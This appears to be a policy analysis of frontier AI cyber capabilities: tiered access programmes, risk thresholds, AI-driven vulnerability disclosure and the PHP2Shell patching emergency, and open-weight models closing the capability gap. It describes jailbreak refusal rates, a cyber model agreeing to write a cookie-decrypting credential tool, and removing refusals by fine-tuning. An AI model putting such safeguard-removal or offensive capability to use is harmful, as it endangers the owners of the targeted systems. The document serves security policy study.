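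Today the hospital would use Blue and a model such as GPT-6 Sol for the test copies, and would need Red for the live portal. If another company hosts the portal, the hospital also needs that company's permission. A live attack could take the portal down while patients are using it, so a hospital without its own penetration testers would do better to hire one of OpenAI's approved partners than to apply for Red.

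### What stays off limits

In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still block approved defenders from using its models to steal credentials, evade detection, keep hidden access to a machine, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. By August it had loosened these limits, at least for Red. Its August announcement includes a sample request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Those cookies can often be used to get into the owner's accounts, so a credential thief would want such a program. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to write it, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. OpenAI presents this as progress because security researchers had complained about the earlier model's refusals.

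What Red users may do therefore depends more on permission than on the techniques they use. OpenAI forbids all users from compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the scope of their authorisation. But a request to attack a server looks the same whether or not the customer owns it. OpenAI relies on identity checks, customers' legal declarations and monitoring, and much of that works only after the fact.

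Someone who couldn't pass the identity check might steal the account of a person who did. From 1 June 2026, individuals using the most capable and permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires logins that resist phishing. These logins work only with the genuine site, so a fake page can't capture anything useful. Organisations could instead declare that their own login systems met this standard. OpenAI later extended the rule to all individual members and made it stricter. Existing members had until 1 October to register a physical security key, and OpenAI does not accept a passkey saved on a phone or computer. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the programming interface also have to connect from network addresses on an approved list. These measures do much less against a dishonest employee, who already has a key and can connect from an approved address.

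### Many applicants or a few partners

Open applications reach people whom Anthropic's first list left out, such as the hospital's security team or a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed but again argued for broad access, objecting in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such limits keep the best tools from defenders. It has also tried to remove the obstacle of cost by offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

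The drawback is that OpenAI has to judge thousands of strangers, and an identity check only establishes a name. A criminal with a clean record and a plausible job can pass it. Mistakes also affect many people at once. In 2026, OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. It apologised but has not disclosed how many accounts were affected or whether it had wrongly given anyone access.

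Monitoring is meant to catch people whom the identity check misses, but OpenAI can see less of some customers' activity than others'. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* explains that OpenAI was wary of customers who reached the model through other companies' platforms, where it knew less about the user and the purpose of a request. Customers with good reasons for privacy, such as hospitals, may also want OpenAI to retain none of their data, which leaves it less to review.

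A small group is easier to monitor, but the contractor leak of Mythos Preview showed that outsiders can still get access. The case for the broad programme is mostly that its lower tier provides limited capabilities. Blue users can get exploits for flaws that already have a patch, which seriously endangers anyone slow to install it, but they get almost none of the advanced help that OpenAI measured in August. That risk seems reasonable given how many defenders get access.

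The two companies now have similar systems. Anthropic also takes applications in tiers, and OpenAI reserves its strongest cyber model for a small group inside Red.

### High and Critical

OpenAI decides when a model needs this sort of treatment under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks that it first published in December 2023. The framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

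- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when a user gives it only a general goal.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For one rated Critical, it also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation. Top management can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

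OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra and was pausing work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later, the company released Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

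A model rated Critical can therefore still be released to the public. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough, partly because the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring. The framework doesn't specify what refusal rate is sufficient.

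Anthropic, by contrast, held back Mythos Preview although its own policy did not require it to. A company's risk thresholds are only a loose guide to whether it will restrict access to a model.

### Why cyber thresholds are hard to set

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its comparison of members' policies, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), reports broad agreement on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks on their own. The wording of the companies' policies varied considerably as of January 2026.

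| Company | What the model has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits |
| Meta (two of its three thresholds) | Take over a well-protected corporate network automatically, or find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them |
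| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker, more than public tools would, to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |

A company first has to choose a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they would attack and how. The Forum recommends starting from the worst outcomes, tracing the steps that lead to them and identifying which steps hold attackers back today. Those obstacles depend heavily on the attacker. A beginner may be unable to write an exploit, whereas a spy agency can write exploits but may struggle to attack thirty targets at once. Most policies focus on beginners, and the Forum concedes that they generally neglect skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most damage. This is odd, given that Anthropic blamed the 2025 espionage campaign on such a group. Companies also have to decide whether helping a million amateurs slightly is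 worse than helping one professional a lot.

Several policies depend on "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives an attacker. The cleanest way to measure it is a controlled trial in which one group attempts a hacking task with the model and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Even a perfect trial would not determine how large the difference must be to cross a threshold. The policies use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these mean.

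The Forum suggests asking whether a model does much better than other available resources, and Amazon's threshold makes the same comparison. Another problem is that these resources now include other companies' models. As those improve, each new model adds less to what attackers can already do, so a model could fall below the threshold while being far more dangerous than one that crossed it a year earlier. OpenAI avoids this by assessing what a model can do without comparing it with other resources. But its definition depends on the word "hardened", and the Forum found little agreement about what counts as best practice in security.

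The last difficulty is deciding what to do with test results. Developers test models with puzzle-like hacking challenges, simulated networks and question sets, and the Forum lists familiar weaknesses in all of them, such as memorised answers and undefended networks. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination shows that a model has crossed a threshold. It also does not prescribe which safeguards should follow.

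OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how much room for judgment this leaves. OpenAI says it used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that could be chained to escape the engine's sandbox. It says it also found a chain of flaws that raised an app's privileges on a popular mobile operating system, and more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel that could give attackers extra privileges. OpenAI still rated the model High, and weeks later it rated Astra Critical. The ratings may differ because Astra completed its attacks without guidance and fully escaped a hardened browser. That would fit the definition, but OpenAI hasn't published how much its researchers helped GPT-5.6-Cyber, so outsiders can't check where it drew the line between High and Critical.

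### Rules that companies can rewrite

OpenAI and Microsoft both use the label "Critical", but without common definitions the two ratings cannot be compared directly. Microsoft applies it to a model that helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities. A government or hospital choosing between two models therefore learns little from the labels. Agreeing on a few terms, starting with "hardened", would help more than adding another tier.

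Nobody outside a company has to confirm its risk ratings. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, and it announced in November that outside assessors would work inside the company. But its own leaders still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. A high rating costs the company money and delays a release, so OpenAI deserves some credit for giving Astra one. A model that a company rates too low is a greater worry, because outsiders would have little reason to look at it closely.

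The companies can also change their rules when they become inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, just as its models were reaching the framework's highest level. The new rules may not be weaker, since OpenAI was tightening its security at the same time. OpenAI keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, according to OpenAI (2026), so the company has no legal duty to keep them.

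The companies have decent reasons for wanting this freedom. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the policy a "living document" that the company expects to revise as it learns more. The Frontier Model Forum adds that what counts as an advanced attack today may become routine defensive practice, and that a threshold should account for how much a model helps defenders. A fixed score would also have worked badly. If OpenAI had written "100% on ExploitBench" into its policy in 2025, the result would have depended partly on old bugs that Astra might have memorized.

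These reasons support revising thresholds as evidence comes in, but they don't justify another provision OpenAI added in 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Attackers who can already use the competitor's model do gain less from OpenAI's, but they still gain something if OpenAI's is better or cheaper. And if several companies adopt the same provision, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

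## Disclosure and patching when AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Controlled access is supposed to give defenders time to repair software, but how much they can repair in that time depends on how fast maintainers write patches and users install them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic wrote in May that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities and now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them. Most of that work follows procedures that predate the models.

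### From a report to an installed patch

A flaw goes through roughly eight steps, though not always in this order.

| Step | Who does it | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher, a company or an AI model | None |
| Validation | The finder, an outside security firm or the maintainers | None |
| Private report | The finder | None |
| Fix | The maintainers | 90 days, after which the finder may publish anyway |
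| CVE identifier | An authorised numbering body, sometimes the maintainers themselves | None |
| Severity score | The maintainers, the numbering body or US government analysts | None |
| Publication | The maintainers and the finder | 90 days, or about 45 days after an earlier patch |
| Installation | Whoever runs the software | None for most organisations |

The 90-day limit is a convention among finders. It gives maintainers time to fix a flaw and a reason to hurry, since the finder can publish the flaw once the limit passes, even if no patch exists.

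The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue is a public list in which each flaw has a number, so that a software maker's warning and a hospital's scanning tool refer to the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE has long run the catalogue with US government money, but many software makers assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. The PHP project has done so since 2019 (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Smaller projects often rely on the code-hosting site GitHub for numbers, and some reviews there now take weeks.

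The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds information to CVE records, including a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of affected products. Organisations use the scores to decide what to patch first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database, and its analysts were already far behind in 2024, two years before Mythos Preview.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies. A 2019 directive gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones. In 2021, CISA added a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Agencies had two weeks by default to fix a flaw in the catalogue, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. The directives don't bind hospitals, companies or state governments, though they can choose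 to follow the deadlines. CISA lists a flaw in the catalogue only after there is evidence of an attack, so the catalogue can't protect the first victims.

### Anthropic's reports and the patches that followed

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

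| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people had reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12.4%) |

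The validity rate doesn't cover every report maintainers received. In both months, well over half the reports went out without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for the raw findings. The May rate also covers only flaws that the model rated high or critical.

The count of "real" flaws is also generous, since it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainer of the download tool curl received five findings, of which one was a vulnerability and three were false alarms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) mentions this case and also compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would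 put off other work to fix many flaws that could wait.

### Why the patch rate misleads

A low patch rate is normal when most reports are new, so a 6% rate is not necessarily bad. Suppose a finder sends ten reports a week and the maintainers patch each flaw exactly eight weeks later. After eight weeks the patch rate is zero. After sixteen weeks it is 50%, although the maintainers have worked at the same speed. If the number of weekly reports grows, the rate stays lower for longer.

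Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low figure in May, when it was still early in the 90-day window. It also said that it misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. Its third reason was that the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws patched by then, which would leave out the slowest cases.

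A fairer measure would follow the flaws reported by a given date and count the share that had patches some months later. Anthropic's totals allow a rough upper limit on that share. By 2 November, every flaw reported by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The real limit may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches and the May total may include duplicates. Still, the newness of the reports cannot fully explain why so few flaws have patches. Between the two dates, reports grew by 3,491 and known patches by 532, so maintainers received six or seven new reports for every known patch.

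Companies that fix their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source projects have. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, who also have to coordinate each repair with the outside party that found the flaw.

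The increase in reported flaws extends well beyond those Anthropic reported. Epoch AI counted serious flaws in the CVE records of 21 large software makers and open-source projects. The June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, but that more people may also have been looking for them.

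### Ledgers that do not agree

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw, which should let outsiders check the totals. When Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, checked them about five months after Glasswing began, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger also contained 82 CVE numbers, while Anthropic's separate CVE list had 70. Garrity suspects that Anthropic used AI to compile the ledger and didn't review it enough.

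Some of Garrity's other criticisms are weaker. His figure of only 0.8% of findings fixed is a share of all 26,153 candidates, most of which nobody had checked or sent to a maintainer. He also doubts Anthropic's validity rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry can count as withdrawn just because an edit gave it a new fingerprint. The same page says that three totals fell between October and November, partly because Anthropic had found many duplicates among its reports. The counts are good enough to show that repairs lag far behind reports, but I would not rely on small changes in them.

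Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes an earlier case in which the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. These cases did no harm, but they show that other people can find the same flaws while a report waits in a queue, and attackers could too.

### The PHP emergency

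In October 2026, a leak exposed two critical flaws in PHP just before the patches were due. PHP is free software that runs on about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether this was "mass hysteria" or a real emergency.

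A developer working for the PHP Foundation, which pays for work on the language, had found the more serious flaw two years earlier, in 2024. It involved how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory, and nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. The PHP security team considered several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many add-ons written by others. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources.

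Researchers using AI then turned the theoretical problem into an attack. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to run code on PHP servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and two weeks later the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. The PHP Foundation had arranged for PHP to be scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it says the later reports made the full danger clear.

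The foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority and eventually worked through weekends. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the proposed fix to 25 September and its final version to 18 October. The fix changed 390 files. The plan was to get patches to the biggest web hosts first and release them to everyone on Thursday 22 October.

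On the Tuesday, an anonymous post and screenshots of an attack tool began circulating online. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. But attackers may have known about the flaws earlier. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches. Whittaker thinks that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

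InfoQ describes website operators struggling that day to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patched version and how to tell that they had installed it. The danger was severe, as rumoured, but much of the advice online was wrong. Daubois found that the most widely repeated stopgap applied only to the less discussed of the two flaws. None of the articles he read mentioned the measure that the official notice listed first for the other flaw.

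Attack traffic rose quickly. By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity captured 35 successful attacks on honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract and study attackers. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) describes this as apparently the first successful use of the flaws. The researcher had deliberately configured his decoys in a way that made the attack easier. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, and Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

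The alarm may still have been justified despite this outcome. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably, large hosts had received patches early, and many other operators hurried to install them. We can't tell how much each factor helped. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased exploit that worked on ordinary production servers, so a skilled attacker could plausibly have built one. Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked and that everyone was also lucky, which seems about right. Secrecy largely held for ten weeks while several organisations knew about the flaws, and it failed when only the last step remained.

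Repairs continued for weeks. Many servers ran outdated versions of PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The October patches covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so owners of older systems had to upgrade, which can break a website. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one caused by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

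### What existing frameworks assume

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is a widely used guide to managing cyber risk. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A hospital that followed the framework well in October would have known which of its servers ran PHP, had someone ready to install the patch, and had a plan for running without its website. But it would still have had to wait for a few PHP developers to write the patch.

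Under the framework, each organisation should manage its own risk. That is sensible for passwords and backups, but thousands of organisations shared the PHP problem and none could fix it alone. Each could also reasonably hope that someone else would pay for the repair. Whittaker complains that large technology companies use PHP without paying their share, and that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

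NIST has adapted the framework into an AI profile, which CSIS describes as guidance on integrating AI safely into an organisation's systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. A model developer can apply this guidance to its own company. But both the framework and the profile are voluntary, so neither obliges a developer to limit how many flaws it reports, check them before reporting or help with repairs.

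The disclosure system also depends on reports arriving at a human pace. When finding a flaw took an expert weeks, the effort limited how many reports a maintainer received. The PHP team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois says ruling out a false report written by a model takes as long as confirming a real one. The 90-day convention gives a maintainer the same amount of time to handle fifty reports as to handle one.

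### The US clearinghouse and CISA's new directives

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws so that they don't overlap, find and validate flaws, and decide which repairs and patches should come first. The order doesn't require the clearinghouse to publish its results, so outsiders may find it hard to judge how well it does this work.

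Such a body could spare maintainers some duplicate work. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same underlying PHP problem within two weeks. But the repair was delayed because the security team had trouble choosing between imperfect fixes and had too few people who understood that part of PHP, not because it had to sort those reports. A clearinghouse in Washington can do little about either cause. It would also collect details of many unpatched flaws in one place, making it an attractive target. A maintainer outside the United States might hesitate to report flaws to a body that includes the NSA, which breaks into foreign systems as part of its work.

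The order also told CISA to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. A shorter federal patching deadline would help once a patch exists, but it wouldn't produce the patch any sooner, and federal directives don't bind the hospitals and banks.

### Money, AI-written patches and shorter deadlines

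Paying maintainers addresses the shortage more directly. The PHP Foundation hired one developer in July to handle security reports and another in September to make PHP harder to attack. It says it could not have put several people on the October repair full time without funding. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through reports. CSIS wants Congress to fund open-source security.

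Most of what Anthropic committed at Glasswing's launch was credits for its own model, which can help a maintainer check a report but don't pay anyone's salary. The June order has a similar weakness. It asked officials to look for existing grants that could support "advanced AI vulnerability detection", which would pay for finding more flaws when the shortage is in repairing them.

AI can take over part of the repair work. The PHP team uses OpenAI's restricted Daybreak Red service to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. For a simple mistake, such as a missing length check, a model may produce a patch that a maintainer can approve in minutes. The PHP repair was much harder because the team had to decide which existing software it was willing to break, and then change hundreds of files. Experts can work on a repair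 for weeks and still miss something, as happened with the incomplete fix in November.

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also shortens Anthropic's 90-day deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for an extension, normally of 14 days. Anthropic says it will try to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it many reports, and will include a suggested patch where it has one. It also says it will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details.

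The argument for shorter deadlines is that a flaw doesn't stay secret for long when many people have models that can find it. The duplicate discoveries support this. But a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more capacity to fix flaws. PHP released its fix 71 days after Calif's report. Under Anthropic's new terms, 30 days plus the usual extension would have run out on 24 September, the day before PHP's team proposed the fix. Anthropic can allow more time for exceptionally complex repairs, and it would probably have done so for software that runs most of the web. Volunteers who maintain a little-known library would have to persuade Anthropic that their repair was just as hard.

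## Kimi K3 and how much time restricted access buys

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes protect software only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, most likely by downloading one. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's answers. Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards. By then, British and American government testers had compared K3 with the best closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

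### Why nobody can control a downloaded model

Anthropic can monitor Mythos users and cut them off because every request passes through its systems. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 runs it on their own machines, so Moonshot never sees their requests and can't monitor them or cut them off. A classifier is a separate program that the user can leave out. If Moonshot decided that K3 was too dangerous, it could take down the files but not delete other people's copies. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

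A model's trained refusals come with its weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. According to AISI research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a few dozen examples can be enough, and the job takes minutes. Open-weight models often have few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers just asked again when it did.

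K3 is far too big for a home computer, which is some obstacle to criminals. Most would have to rent AI chips from a company that could, in principle, watch for abuse, but they could choose a company that doesn't.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

K3 was well behind the leading American models in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, gives it 32% on ExploitBench, a test built on old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 could not run its own code on any of the 41 bugs, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

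K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. One success in ten is of some use to an attacker who can make ten attempts, though on a real network the nine failures might alert someone. K3 also improved on GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11.

The institutes called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and its overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, with a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no defenders, and the American models ran without their system-level safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The public versions of the American models would have blocked many such requests, so the gap between them and K3 was probably smaller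 for a criminal with an ordinary account.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain K3's weakness at exploits. If the stronger model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few for the weaker model to learn from. That would be a welcome side effect of closed models' safeguards, but it doesn't seem to have lasted, judging by Moonshot's next model.

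### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%.

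The filtering had a small effect, removing about a sixth of the gain. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, and would have risen by 57.5 without filtering. The remaining 48 points presumably came from K3.1 Pro being better at programming and more persistent as an agent, much as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview. A developer can hardly remove programming from the training data, as it can with texts about hacking.

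The timing may also have weakened the filter. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a huge body of text. If so, filtering began after K3.1 Pro had absorbed whatever K3 had learned about attacks. Filtering from the start of training might remove more of this knowledge, but defenders would lose some of it too.

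Fine-tuning could restore part of what Moonshot removed. This should be harder than removing a refusal, because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, while a filtered model has to learn it. But the missing material is public, since security researchers publish exploits and explain them in detail. An attacker could train the model on this material or let the model look it up while it works. The cost of retraining a model this large would deter amateurs more than it would a state.

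In December, an outside test found that K3.1 Pro was strong even without such help. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one network had live antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on all three, refused nothing and cost about $42 per successful run. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI had no unfiltered K3.1 Pro for comparison, so the filtering may have made some difference, but it did not keep the model below the capability level that Anthropic had restricted in June.

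Z.ai instead deliberately trained its August model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities, then held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw reported by Anthropic, so the delay left almost no time to find flaws or install the patches.

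### Three months or seven

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two months to ten. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its combined cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on an index of general ability. Both measured the lag from the date a closed model first reached the open model's score.

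Much of the difference between these estimates comes from which abilities they measure. An open-weight model can be close to the frontier in general ability and still be poor at exploits, as K3 was. Raschka puts K3 only 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, although it had just failed to use any ExploitBench bug to run its own code. Epoch AI also found a shorter lag for general ability, averaging four months since January 2026.

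The two estimates also cover different models, since Barry's came out before K3.1 Pro's weights did. The lag also depends on the end date used. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released. Raschka's figure of 93 days includes the 29 days that had passed since then, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model is released.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That rule is sensible for general customers, but it can leave out the period that matters here, when selected defenders have a model and the public does not. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests,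 deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

AISI's figures are the most useful for judging controlled access. In July it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and in December it judged the gap broadly unchanged. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June, and a model that performed comparably on AISI's networks was available for download on 4 November, almost five months later. The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview by early April, so their head start was closer to seven months, or less if GLM-5.3 had already matched that older model.

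In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already made the dispute over access pointless. K3's results a month later suggest that this was premature, though his case was much stronger by November.

### Is that long enough to repair anything?

Suppose selected defenders get a restricted model on day zero. An open-weight model catches up after 93 days by Raschka's figure, or after about 198 days by the middle of Epoch AI's range. The table shows what happens to one flaw in each of three organisations. The patching times come from Anthropic's two-week average for serious flaws and the 71 days between Calif's report and PHP's release. The other times are assumptions.

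| Days needed | Browser maker | Clinic that updates quickly | Hospital that updates quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 14 | 60 | 60 |
| Check and report it | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Write the patch | 14 | 71 | 71 |
| Install it | 14 | 14 | 90 |
| **Total** | **49** | **159** | **235** |
| Time to spare with a 93-day lag | 44 | −66 | −142 |
| Time to spare with a 198-day lag | 149 | 39 | −37 |

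The browser maker finishes in time on either estimate. Mozilla's experience suggests that this column is realistic. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The clinic finishes in time only on the longer estimate. The hospital is late on both, but it would finish 23 days early on the longer one if it installed updates within 30 days, which it can do without access to any restricted model.

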